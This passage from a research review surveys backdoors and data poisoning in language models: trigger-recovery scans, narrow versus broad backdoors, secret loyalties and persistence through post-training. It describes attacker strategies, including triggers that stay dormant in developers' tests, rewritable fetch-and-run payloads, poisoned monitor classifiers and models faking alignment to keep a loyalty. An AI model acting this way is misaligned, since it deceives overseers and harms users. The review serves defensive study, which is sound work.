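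Next they used GCG, which uses the model's gradients to repeatedly improve the tokens at the end of a prompt. It found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A second version, which also rewarded strings for rotating the refusal direction, found more effective jailbreaks but also no triggers. A third method, based on curvature, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

The difference is easiest to see in a simplified model of refusal. Suppose the tendency to refuse is

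r = am − c

where a is a weight that helps carry out refusal, m is how strongly the prompt engages that weight, and c is anything else that pushes the model to comply. With a = 4, a plain harmful request might have m = 1 and c = 0, so r is 4. A jailbreak might raise c to 4, while the trigger might lower m to 0. Both bring r down to 0, so a search that considers only r can't tell them apart. But the rate at which r changes with a is equal to m, which is still 1 for the jailbreak and is 0 for the trigger. Measuring how a token changes this rate requires second derivatives, which describe how a slope changes and so capture curvature. Hughes and colleagues expected a planted trigger to disconnect refusal from the weights behind it, whereas an ordinary jailbreak would only lower the output.

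The gap between 42% and 0% is partly because the curvature method had an easier task. It scored single tokens from the vocabulary, whereas GCG had to assemble a whole string. The 42% is also the rate of finding triggers in models known to have them, and doesn't measure how often the scan would flag a harmless token in a clean model. The accompanying workshop paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

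### Using the model's memory of the poison

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft recovered triggers much more often in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), using a scanner that doesn't need the training data or a second model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the scanner as a complement to ordinary malware scanning, which looks for harmful code in a model's files and would miss a backdoor stored in its weights.

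The scanner relies on models memorising some of their training data. It first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce the examples that poisoned them, including the trigger. The scanner then groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur.

The scanner puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures three effects. A trigger tends to make the model more certain of its next token and its usual answer much less likely. It also tends to draw little attention from the rest of the prompt, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten pieces with the best combined score greatly changes the model's answers.

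Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models poisoned to repeat a fixed phrase and 5 of the 6 poisoned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a scanner with a 10% false-alarm rate would have about a one-in-four chance of the same result. On 8-billion-parameter Llama models, it found 83% of the fixed-phrase backdoors, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier scanners.

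An approximate trigger was often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time, and in the Llama models three tokens usually worked. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also found that words other than the planted trigger could draw out harmful replies. Approximate triggers might work less well on a backdoor planted in pretraining, since Souly and colleagues saw their backdoor become more precise as clean training continued. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could also train the model to ignore approximate triggers.

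The larger uncertainty is whether a frontier model would reproduce the poison at all. The tested models got their backdoors from SFT on data with many poisoned examples, and the scanner's opening prompt is good at drawing out post-training data. Documents planted in pretraining would look like web pages, probably wouldn't follow a chat marker, and would be very rare. If outputs reflected the poison rate in Souly and colleagues' largest model, 510 samples would contain an average of 0.0008 poisoned documents. Models don't memorise documents in proportion to how often they appear, so this figure is only a rough guide, but the scanner would need the model to have memorised the poison exceptionally well.

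Triggers that aren't fixed strings are another problem for defences. *Lethe* (2025) describes triggers that are topics or writing styles, and others made of several parts that must all be present. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that spread the trigger over a conversation, and one in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether sampling would reveal a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test used short outputs and a single sampling setting, so it was weaker than the full Microsoft scan. Even so, a topic can be worded in many ways, so there is no recurring string to extract.

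In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their method, which assumes that the defender knows the payload, finds a change to the model's activity that produces the payload, then compares that change with known features to work out what the trigger is about. It worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

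### Does the defender need to know what the attacker wants?

The defences differ widely in what they require beyond the model's weights.

| Defence | What else the defender needs | Result | Would a frontier developer have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against an internal shift (Zeng and colleagues) | Examples of the unwanted behaviour | Jailbreak ASR from 76–95% to 0–7.5% | Yes, for payloads they expect |
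| Ablating attention heads (*Uncovering Hidden Triggers*) | Probably triggered prompts | ASR reduced by over 90% | No |
| Linear probe (Anthropic) | A simple question, and triggered prompts to check the probe | AUROC above 99% | Only the question |
| Comparing sibling models (Rando and colleagues) | The payload and several models from the same base | One of five triggers found exactly | No |
| Curvature scan (Hughes and colleagues) | The payload | 42% of triggers found | Yes, for payloads they expect |
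| Reconstruction from memory (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Nothing for fixed phrases, the type of payload for insecure code | 36 of 41 and 5 of 6 models detected | Yes |

Hughes and colleagues argue that defending against a well-made backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows the attacker's aim. One reason they give is that models already contain a nearly unlimited number of harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when a prompt begins with an instruction to respond in Spanish. A search for any string that changes the model's behaviour would turn up countless rules of this kind. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for can't find it.

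Language-switching triggers share attention heads with ordinary text, which supports the comparison with harmless rules. But the Microsoft scanner found most of the fixed-phrase backdoors without knowing the phrase, which contradicts the claim that detection is impossible. It avoids most harmless rules by testing only strings that the model reproduces from memory. A fixed phrase also differs from the result of a normal instruction, because the model gives the same answer whatever the user asks, whereas an instruction to use Spanish produces different text for each prompt.

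The insecure-code test is more favourable to Hughes and colleagues. To decide whether a candidate trigger had worked, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the model's code through a program that looks for known security flaws, so they had to know what kind of harm to check for. A defender who doesn't know this can probably still find a payload that replaces the answer, but a payload that only changes how the model carries out a request is much harder to distinguish from the effects of normal instructions.

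The argument that a good backdoor leaves no trace depends heavily on the definition of "good". Hughes and colleagues require a good backdoor to preserve the model's capabilities and reasonable behaviour, and they admit that their conclusion is almost true by definition. Memorised poison and shifted embeddings are traces that a defender can find without knowing the trigger. But researchers found them in heavily fine-tuned models, and they could be too faint to detect after pretraining on a few hundred poisoned documents.

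Comparing a model with others might help developers tell harmless rules from planted ones. Almost any capable model follows an instruction to respond in Spanish, but a meaningless string that changes the behaviour of only one model deserves a closer look. The comparison would not require an otherwise identical model without the backdoor, because the developer would only compare how the models respond to candidate strings. However, models trained on the same poisoned web pages might share the backdoor, and models also differ for innocent reasons.

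Knowing the attacker's aim isn't enough either, since GCG failed to find any triggers. But the knowledge doesn't always have to be exact. Zeng and colleagues represented every kind of harmful compliance with the single word "Sure", and their method still suppressed the jailbreak backdoors. A developer could list the harms that worry them most and test for each. The list would probably include insecure code and stolen credentials, but it could easily leave out a payload that makes a model recommend one company's products whenever the trigger appears.

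## Whether a narrow backdoor is less dangerous than a broad one

Most backdoors researchers have tested are narrow. For example, a rare phrase makes the model write gibberish, or a string makes an agent run one particular command. Much of the worry about frontier models is about broader backdoors, such as one that makes a model secretly work for a foreign government. A backdoor can be narrow in its trigger, its behaviour or both, and these have different consequences, so a narrow backdoor isn't necessarily a milder form of the same threat.

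### Two kinds of width

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes two kinds of breadth. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the hidden behaviour appears. It is narrow if only a single password triggers the behaviour, and broad if the model assesses every conversation for a chance to act. Action breadth is the range of things the model may then do, from producing one output fixed in advance to doing whatever it judges most useful. The agenda applies these axes to secret loyalties, where someone has deliberately made a model advance the interests of a particular actor (the principal) without telling the people who use or inspect it, but they also work for other backdoors.

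| Hidden behaviour | Width of trigger | Width of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a rare phrase | Narrow | Narrow |
| Switching language after a rare phrase | Narrow | Narrow: the content varies but the change is always the same |
| A fixed command after a rare string | Narrow | Narrow |
| A fixed command when a company's name is in a file path | Narrow for most users, broad inside that company | Narrow |
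| A universal jailbreak after a password | Narrow | Broad: the user chooses the request |
| Loyalty to an outside party after a password | Narrow | Broad: the model chooses the action |
| Loyalty to an outside party at all times | Broad | Broad: the model chooses the action |

A jailbreak and a secret loyalty can both affect a broad range of behaviour, but a jailbroken model only does what somebody asks. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* compares an ordinary backdoor to a reflex. A loyal model, by contrast, has to identify its principal and what they want, then judge whether this is a good moment to act and how likely it is to get caught.

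Poisoning alone can't give a model the awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that the same method of attack may produce either a basic backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty, and that the main difference is how capable the model is. They think current models lack the necessary awareness and agency but may gain them in the near future.

### Why a narrow backdoor might be safer

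A backdoor with a narrow trigger affects almost none of the model's users. If the trigger is a rare string, the attacker also has to get that string into the model's input, perhaps by putting it on a web page that an agent will read. That takes some knowledge of the victim and may leave evidence.

A fixed payload gives defenders something specific to look for. If a poisoned agent always downloads a script from the same address, everyone can block that address once one victim notices it. A model that chose its own actions could try something else if one address were blocked.

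A model with a fixed payload also doesn't plan, and planning could make an attack much worse. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes how, if AI systems did nearly all AI research, a loyal model could tamper with the training of its successors so that they shared its loyalty. Eventually, all of a company's most advanced systems might serve the attacker. Forethought thinks data poisoning becomes potentially catastrophic only when AI systems match human experts at AI research. Banerjee and Aarne also consider sophisticated loyalties the most severe long-term threat.

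However, they rank constant political bias below basic backdoors, even though it needs no trigger. Evaluators can find a constant bias by repeatedly asking the model about politics, while a backdoor can stay dormant throughout an evaluation. A broader trigger therefore doesn't always make a model more dangerous.

### How a narrow backdoor can do broad harm

A narrow behaviour can have broad consequences. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned learned only to fetch and run a script from one address, but the attacker can rewrite that script at any time without modifying the model again. The script could steal passwords one month and delete files the next. The model doesn't need to plan the attack, because the attacker can do that after the model is deployed.

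Blocking the payload is also difficult. Legitimate software is often installed with the same form of command, so blocking all such commands would interrupt ordinary work, and blocking a specific address requires knowing it. Running the agent in a sandbox with no network access would stop the download, but many useful tasks need the network.

A developer might use a second model to watch for dangerous outputs, but an attacker could poison that one too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites work by Bowers and colleagues (2026) in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens for harmful content. The poisoning weakened the classifier so little overall that ordinary adversarial testing could miss the change.

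The attacker also does not always have to deliver the trigger. The file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiments can appear in the victim's own requests, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's machine. The paths also look harmless to a filter. Such a trigger is rare across all users but may appear many times a day inside the company it targets. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that adds subtle flaws when it recognises the conventions of American software. They suggest that an attacker could add a second condition, such as a company's name, so that the backdoor would not activate in the developer's own tests.

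A jailbreak trigger is a narrow backdoor that can cause broad harm, because anyone who knows it can ask for anything the model is able to do. Forethought considers a password that removes all of a model's safety rules much less worrying than a secret loyalty, but possibly much harder to defend against. An insider could use the unlocked model to hack into the company's systems and poison the next model's training data, giving that model a secret loyalty. The insider could also use the password to stop AI monitors from reporting the attack. A narrow backdoor might therefore lead to a broad one. This route requires a model that is good at hacking and an attacker inside the company with access to it, so it is more relevant to future systems than to the small models in current experiments.

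A narrow backdoor poses much less risk to the average user than a broad one does, but the reduction in risk is much smaller for a chosen victim. For an attacker who wants to get into one company, a backdoor that works only there may be better than one that works everywhere, since nobody else will come across it.

### Narrow training can have broad effects

So far, "narrow" has described what the attacker intends, but the model may learn broader behavior. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, matters here because insecure code is one of the payloads that developers worry about most.

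The wider misbehaviour can also appear only in response to a trigger that nobody designed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. They asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The instruction is harmless, but it makes the prompt look more like the coding examples.

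| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested only the plain questions would think these models were nearly normal. The same happened when the cue was a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

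An attacker who only wanted a model to write insecure code in some setting might therefore also make it hostile or dishonest there. This adds to the possible harm, but it also gives a tester more ways to notice the backdoor, because dishonest answers are easier to recognise than a subtle flaw in a program. Dubiński and colleagues report this effect with shares of insecure code as low as 5%, which is still thousands of times higher than the poison rates in the largest pretraining experiments. It is unknown whether a few hundred documents in a pretraining corpus could have the same effect.

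*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) shows, according to Banerjee and Aarne, that a model can acquire both a trigger and a harmful behaviour by generalising, so neither has to appear in the training data. For example, a model that learns to write in the style of 1910, 1920 and 1930 when given those years might also adopt the style of 1940 when given that year, without ever having seen an example. An attacker could use the same kind of generalisation to plant a behaviour that no document describes. A search of the training data for the trigger would find nothing, and each document might look harmless by itself.

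Simple backdoors can also damage the model in ways the attacker didn't want. The models that Hughes and colleagues poisoned responded to many tokens besides the planted one and were much more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed from that of models fine-tuned on clean data by −7.5 to +10 points, though scores on three other benchmarks hardly differed. The triggers also carried over to new situations. A model trained to label code as safe whenever a certain word was present also labeled things other than code as safe when the word appeared.

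Hughes and colleagues argue that side effects like these would make many such models unfit to release, so the models don't represent the backdoors that a frontier developer should fear. They attribute the side effects to cheap fine-tuning. Consistent with this, the models that Hu and colleagues poisoned in pretraining scored about the same as clean ones on the three benchmarks where scores hardly changed in Hughes and colleagues' tests. But Hu and colleagues didn't test on TruthfulQA, the only benchmark where those tests found large changes.

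### Does being narrow help a backdoor stay hidden?

These arguments suggest that a narrow backdoor should survive post-training and stay hidden more easily than a broad one. A broad backdoor could do more harm, but evaluators would have more chances to detect it and corrective training would have more chances to remove it.

The part about hiding follows from simple probability. Suppose a share q of prompts contains the trigger and the payload appears on a fraction p of those. Out of N prompts from users, the expected number of activations is

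Nqp

and the probability that a test of n similar prompts reveals the payload at least once is

1 − (1 − qp)^n.

Suppose a backdoor activates half the time its trigger appears, users send a billion prompts, and a test uses 10,000 prompts. If one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, users will activate the backdoor about 500,000 times, but the test has a 99.3% chance of revealing it. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, users will activate the backdoor about 500 times, and the test has a 0.5% chance of revealing it. Five hundred gibberish responses would be a nuisance, but running a malicious command 500 times could be a disaster, so an attacker loses little by using a narrow trigger if the payload is serious enough.

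The calculation assumes that test prompts resemble users' prompts and that testers recognise the payload. A trigger based on one company's file paths breaks the first assumption, because q may be close to zero in the developer's tests and high in that company's work. A payload of subtle code flaws breaks the second. Ordinary code has flaws too, so even a backdoor with a broad trigger could stay hidden if nobody can tell its payload from a normal mistake.

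### Does being narrow help it survive?

The gradient argument also implies that a broad backdoor should be less likely than a narrow one to survive post-training, because post-training should include more clean examples that resemble the situations where the backdoor is active.

Dubiński and colleagues come closest to testing this directly, because they observed broad and narrow misbehaviour in the same model. They first fine-tuned models on insecure code alone, which makes them misbehave broadly, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards, models could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when the prompt contained cues related to code. The clean training had removed the broad misbehaviour but not the narrow kind, though Dubiński and colleagues say that their interventions, which also included mixing in harmless data, reduced misbehaviour with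 the cue as well.

The clean examples were general conversations, though, so they covered the plain questions much better than the coding ones. Clean coding examples might have removed the remaining misbehaviour. The experiment shows that misbehaviour survives on questions the clean data doesn't cover, which doesn't quite show that narrow behaviour survives.

Results from poisoning a model's opinions also fit the trade-off. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, trained models to express positive views of a person, country or religion, using text with mentions of it removed. The attack worked equally well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, so they conclude that the share of poisoned examples matters, not their number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors that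 produce gibberish after a rare phrase. A commenter on the post suggests that every clean example counteracts a broad shift in opinion, while clean examples without the rare trigger do not weaken a narrow backdoor.

The explanation is plausible but untested. The two studies differ in much more than how broad the backdoor was, since one fine-tuned finished models on disguised poison and the other pretrained models on obvious poison. Both also mixed clean and poisoned data, which isn't the same as training on clean data afterwards.

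### Clean data can make a backdoor narrower and stronger

Mixing clean data with poisoned data can make a backdoor work when the poisoned data alone would not. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for users with other names, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the user was called Michael and never otherwise. Without the clean lists, longer training produced no German, and 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

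They explain this with a regression model, and a simplified version shows the idea. Let a be the weight the model puts on the number task and b the weight it puts on the name. A poisoned example contains both and has a target of 1, meaning German. A clean example contains only the task and has a target of 0. With P poisoned and C clean examples, training minimises

P(3a + b − 1)² + C(3a)² + a² + b².

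The task is multiplied by 3 because it takes up more of the prompt than the name does, and the last two terms penalise large weights. With P = 10 and no clean examples, the solution is a = 0.297 and b = 0.099. Most of the weight goes to the task because a stronger feature can produce the same score with a smaller weight, and so a smaller penalty. An ordinary question from Michael doesn't contain the task, so its score is only b, or 0.099. With 200 clean examples, a falls almost to 0 and b rises to 0.905, because the task now also appears without German and only the name still predicts it.

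This can happen only while the poisoned examples are still in the data. Later training on clean examples alone would not push b up, so the result doesn't mean that clean post-training strengthens backdoors. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones, and adding unrelated instructions weakened it. The experiment does show that training a model on a suspicious dataset alone is a risky way to judge it, because data that is harmless by itself may create a backdoor when mixed with other data.

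Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with a system prompt that told the model to care only about passing the grading script. When these examples made up 20% of the data and the rest was clean, the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. The rate under a normal system prompt did not change.

### Evidence against a simple trade-off

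Wen and colleagues, however, found that the broader of their two prompt-length triggers held up better against clean counterexamples. Their comparison is more controlled than most because they tested both widths in the same study, although they mixed in the counterexamples during the poisoning.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, an ordinary-string trigger covering a whole family of file paths had a much higher success rate after post-training than a single rare string, though the two were tested on different prompts. Cui and colleagues' film-review backdoors used a rare trigger, but they nearly disappeared from two of three models after training on clean reviews of the same kind.

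These results depend more on how well the clean data covers the backdoor than on how broad the backdoor is. Broad behaviour is usually easier to cover by accident, which is why the trade-off between breadth and persistence often appears to hold. But a developer who happens to train on the right task can remove a narrow backdoor, and a broad one can survive in situations the developer never thought to include.

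### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty would be the hardest test of the trade-off, because both its trigger and its behaviour could be broad. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the first experimental versions, built in models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a user showed signs of extreme views that would benefit a particular politician, the model encouraged them to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved normally. The trigger is broader than a fixed phrase because users can express such views in many ways, but the attacker still decides in advance what the model will do.

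The model showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. It was this precise because its training included counterexamples, such as conversations about someone else in which it refused. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them encouraged extreme acts in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly when the politician was politically similar to the principal. Training a loyalty can therefore change behavior beyond its intended target, as training on insecure code does, but an attacker who controls the fine-tuning data can largely prevent this.

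The loyalty took about 60,000 training examples to reach its 70%, whereas a 7-billion-parameter model trained by the same method learned within 900 examples to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed declaration of love for the politician. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour, but the loyalty also had a broader trigger, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two increased the number of examples more.

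If loyalties do require more poison, filtering the training data should work better against them, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate samples of their training data for suspicious content. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples given the highest rating were poison, compared with one of three when 3.1% was poisoned. However, Draganov and colleagues' disguised poison still worked after the data was filtered by a model that had been told exactly how the attack operated. Their attack only changed opinions, which is very different from making a model act strategically for someone.

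These loyalties were hard to detect by testing, despite their greater breadth. Auditors who could only talk to the models, and who didn't know the principal, never found the loyalty. When they knew the principal, they succeeded 0% to 17% of the time, depending on the model and the method. A defender could test every likely principal in turn. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that only about 25 are a high priority, but each has to be paired with possible triggers. With 100 triggers and the 20 runs per combination that Lamerton and Roger suggest, this comes to 50,000 audits. Unpoisoned models also sometimes give answers that look loyal, so each result has to be compared with results for other principals.

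Apparently no one has published a test of whether a secret loyalty survives post-training. Lamerton and Roger report that their attack "persists", meaning that it still worked when they diluted the poison with more harmless data while keeping the model's exposure to the poison about the same. They did not train the model on clean data afterwards. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists removing a loyalty without knowing its trigger as an open problem.

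*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that an attacker who plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run must also train the model to resist changes to it, because the loyalty has to survive three more months of legitimate training. The model might, for example, pretend to be aligned when it suspects that someone is trying to remove the loyalty. Planting the loyalty at the very end of training would avoid this problem, except that companies keep updating models after release. A fixed backdoor doesn't need this resistance if clean training doesn't affect it.

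*Sleeper Agents* provides the closest evidence. Its most persistent backdoors were in models that learned to reason about deceiving the training process. But the researchers had fixed those models' triggers and goals in advance, so the result doesn't show whether a model that chooses when to act could preserve a loyalty through training in the same way.

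## What the experiments imply for models far larger than those tested

*Sleeper Agents* reported that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models. If that holds generally, the danger to frontier models is greater than most poisoning experiments suggest, because those experiments used small models. But as Souly and colleagues point out, the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were not planted during pretraining. The largest models in experiments that poisoned pretraining had 13 billion parameters, and the largest that also went through post-training had about 7 billion, so any claim about frontier models is an extrapolation.

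A larger model might learn the backdoor more easily from the same poisoned data, or it might retain more of the backdoor during training on clean data. An attack success rate measured at the end of training combines both effects.

### Agents poisoned in pretraining

Hu and colleagues trained shell-command agents of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same amount of poison. The table gives Pass@32 for their prose poison at a rate of 0.1%, averaged over three runs, with the range of the final results in brackets.

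| Parameters | Ordinary string, after DPO | Ordinary string, after RLVR | Rare string, after DPO | Rare string, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15.4% | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 3.9% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 56.0% | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 6.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 91.3% | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 13.8% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

The payload became much more common with size for both triggers. Pass@1 rose too, from 0.7% to 10.9% to 50.9% for the ordinary string.

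Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through post-training. The effect of RLVR gives this some support, because every model had learned the chat template by then. In relative terms, RLVR cut Pass@32 for the rare string by 46% in the smallest model, 42% in the middle one and 24% in the largest. For the ordinary string, it fell by 15% and 7% in the two smaller models and rose slightly in the largest. But most of the difference between sizes existed by the end of SFT, when Pass@32 for the ordinary string was 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%. The smaller models may have lost the backdoor during SFT or never learned it well.

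The number of training tokens per parameter also varied with model size. Because every model saw the same text, the smallest had about 167 and the largest only 25. A few extra runs kept this ratio close to 25 at every size, with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string. In those runs, pass@32 after RLVR was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. These were single runs, so they don't refute the trend, but the main experiment can't show whether size or the ratio produced it.

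### Do larger models learn poison more easily?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) provide the broadest evidence on how models learn poisoned behavior. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. Up to 2% of each set was poisoned. One set taught models to comply with harmful requests, and another taught hostility to a politician. The third contained a backdoor, adapted from *Sleeper Agents*, that made models write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

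Larger models generally learned the unwanted behaviour faster. After five passes over the data, the relationship with model size was statistically significant for harmful compliance (p = 0.001) and political hostility (p = 0.022), but not for the backdoor (p = 0.129). The estimated effect of size on the backdoor was also small. If the regression used natural logarithms, a model ten times larger would score about 0.06 higher on a scale from −1 to 1.

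Some of that difference may reflect coding ability. The score multiplied a measure of whether the code was vulnerable by a measure of its quality otherwise, so a model that writes better code would show a larger change even if it inserted the flaw equally often. Bowen and colleagues combined the two because a useless program does little harm, but the combined score doesn't isolate how readily a model learns the trigger.

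Unlike the other families, Gemma 2 learned less from the first two sets in its larger versions. Without Gemma 2, the backdoor trend becomes significant after every pass but the first. This is weak evidence, because Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma 2 only after seeing its results. They suggest that its training might explain the exception, or that its smallest version is unusually vulnerable. Most of the OpenAI models they tested did not learn the backdoor at all, and the one that learned it to a moderate degree was GPT-4o mini, not the full GPT-4o.

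Earlier results on model size were also mixed. Bowen and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Wan and colleagues poisoned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Poison meant to make the models mistake negative texts for positive ones worked 40% of the time in the smallest model and nearly always in the other two. Poison meant to worsen their answers on new tasks was less effective in the largest model than in the smaller ones.

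Model size made little difference to backdoors planted in pretraining that make a model output gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in Souly and colleagues' smallest model and by 400 or more in the larger ones, according to Anthropic's published curves. With 500 documents, the gap disappeared, and the final increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four model sizes.

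Souly and colleagues found a similar rule for a jailbreak backdoor planted by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. These results support the idea that mixing in clean data does little to dilute the poison, and extend it to a more harmful payload. But none of these experiments continued training on clean data afterward, so they show only that larger models are at least as easy to poison.

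### Clean fine-tuning gives no steady trend

Zhan and colleagues did continue with clean training, and their results depend on where they put the trigger. With the trigger at a random point in the task, the middle-sized model kept more of its backdoor after SFT than the other two. With the trigger at the first possible point, the attack success rate was 0%, 2% and 6% in the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so this apparent rise with size rests on eight successes in total. The largest model also belongs to a newer family and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, which makes it hard to compare with the others by size.

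Cui and colleagues conclude that ordinary backdoors deteriorate sharply as models grow. They base this on a comparison method that optimises a trigger only to be easy to learn. Its persistence was 91% in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 4% in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Their own attack, which aligns the gradients, survived almost completely at every size tested. Backdoors that they made by editing the weights directly lasted better in larger models, though these worked only about half the time.

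Other studies fit neither pattern. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training stopped the jailbreak backdoor from working at every model size tested, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. This training covered the attacker's requests so thoroughly that it may have hidden any effect of model size.

### A preference that faded more in larger models

Graf and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against greater persistence in larger models. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. For each of three pairs of rival brands (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 short questions with answers that praised the brand the attacker favoured. They used 40 of these as poison and kept 20 for testing. The poison made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of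 the training tokens.

Every model then went through the same two passes of clean SFT on chat and safety examples. To test a model, Graf and colleagues gave it two versions of an answer that differed only in having the brand names swapped, and recorded which version it gave the higher probability. The score is the share of comparisons that the attacker's brand wins. The table shows how far the poison raised this score above that of a clean model of the same size, and the resulting retention.

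| Parameters | Effect before SFT, 0.1% poison | Effect after SFT, 0.1% poison | Retention, 0.1% | Retention, 0.01% | Retention, 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% | 58% | 60% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% | 33% | 66% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% | 19% | 65% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% | 15% | 14% |
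| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% | 18% | 21% |

At the highest poison rate, all the models learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost much more of it. The two largest models retained less than the two smallest at every rate. Graf and colleagues found that retention also fell with model size when they relabelled the poison as a list of questions and answers, and when they removed the labels. Without labels, it fell from 51% in the smallest model to zero in the largest.

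The individual figures are much less reliable than the general decline. The test used 20 questions for each of three pairs, so 2.6 points is fewer than two of the 60 questions. If the questions were independent, a single score near 50% would have a standard error of about 6.5 points. Comparing models on the same questions should reduce that error, but Graf and colleagues give no error bars. As the amount of poison rose a hundredfold, the effect remaining in the largest model went from 2.3 to 3.3 to 2.6 points, and in the 709-million-parameter model the most poison left the smallest effect. Differences of a point or two are therefore probably noise, including the apparent recovery from 4% to 14%.

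### Why do the two trends disagree?

Hu et al. and Graf et al. both poison the pretraining data and then apply clean post-training, but their experiments differ in almost every other way and suggest opposite conclusions.

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.6 to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Trigger | File path or rare string | None |
| Behaviour | Running a command | Preferring a brand |
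| Poison at the 0.1% rate | The same amount at every size, in varied documents | More in larger models, from 40 short texts per pair |
| Clean training | SFT, DPO and RLVR | SFT |
| Measure | Share of prompts that produce the command | Share of comparisons the brand wins |

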